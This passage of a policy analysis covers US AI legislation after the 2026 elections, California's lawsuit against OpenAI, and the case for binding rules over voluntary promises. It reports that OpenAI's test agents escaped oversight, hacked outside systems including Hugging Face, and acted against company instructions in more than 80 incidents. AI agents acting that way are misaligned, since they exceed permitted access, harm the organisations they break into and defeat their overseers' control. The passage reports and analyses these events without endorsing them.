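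Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a bill that Trump opposed would need considerable Republican support. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

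### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit relies on laws much older than SB 53, according to which the state makes two claims, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It first alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

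The first claim is the more direct test of whether the state can enforce public promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. "Constant oversight" is fairly definite, so evidence that nobody was watching could prove the claim false.

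On the nuisance claim, California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim may be harder to prove, because the known intrusions affected particular organisations and much of the danger to the wider public comes from what future agents might do.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is still higher than anything OpenAI had told the public, so an official with legal powers learned something that months of voluntary disclosure had left out.

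California Attorney General Rob Bonta says he didn't learn much more from the state's subpoenas. According to his complaint, quoted second-hand in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more.

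OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. He is right that other companies' models have broken into outside systems. That may justify suing them too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests. The later reports can't make earlier statements true either, though a judge might consider the reports when deciding what the company still needs to change.

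California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would also force the company to install monitoring and secure its test environments. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after counting thousands of individual communications as violations.

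No court has yet ruled on any of California's allegations. Florida had already taken a similar approach in June, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The state's Attorney General alleges that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida's case concerns harm to users, including children, whereas California's covers tests that OpenAI never offered to customers.

If California wins, companies may respond by promising less. A vague statement is harder to prove false, and a company that makes no statement can't be accused of misleading anyone. A law against deception therefore works better alongside a duty to publish a safety framework. SB 53 imposes that duty on the largest developers, although they can still choose undemanding commitments.

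### Binding rules compared with promises

Opponents of binding rules worry first about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what safety rules for a few frontier developers would cost.

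The direct costs of those rules seem modest. Two audits a year at the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would cost about $2 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $20 billion. The burden falls more heavily on smaller companies, as critics of the big developers say, and this is a good reason for a revenue threshold. But a threshold also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the main duties.

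Conflicting state rules are a more serious burden, because a company might have to prepare slightly different reports for each state. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warns that such a patchwork could disrupt innovation. This concern is mostly an argument for a single federal law. The new version of the FRONTIER Act would solve only part of the problem, since states could still add their own requirements.

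Law is also slow to change. A legislature that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations can't know what models trained with less computing power will be able to do a few years later. Voluntary arrangements can adapt faster. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, well before any American law required them. To address this, the June draft would have its audit rules expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. That would force lawmakers to reconsider the details, but it might also leave a gap in the rules.

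Paper compliance, in which a company meets a rule's wording but not its purpose, is probably the best-supported objection to legal duties. Gujarat's factories were legally required to hire auditors, but many of the audits were false. Better rules about who chose, paid and checked the auditors prevented most of this, so the problem was partly how the law was written. A voluntary audit can be just as unreliable, and the company can also cancel it.

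The main argument for binding rules is that they apply to competitors as well. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is good evidence for this argument, because the company said in effect that it couldn't sustain a precaution that its rivals didn't take. A law that imposed the same precaution on all of them would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, though not all of it, since American rules may not apply to a Chinese developer that doesn't operate in the United States. Some companies apparently see the advantage of such rules. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference in September that disclosure and third-party audits had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

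Supporters also expect laws to last longer than promises, but the record is mixed. A company can revise its own policy when a rival catches up, as Anthropic could, but it can't repeal a statute. Governments, however, also reverse their own rules. Wang and colleagues point out that President Biden's binding order on AI was later rescinded, while nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments. They also find little evidence so far on whether voluntary or mandatory AI rules work better, since most of these rules are very recent.

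That uncertainty matters less for duties that are easy to keep and that companies have other reasons to accept, such as warning each other about jailbreaks, so promises may be enough for those. Promises to delay a valuable model are much less dependable, because a company that keeps one can lose customers to a competitor that made no such promise.
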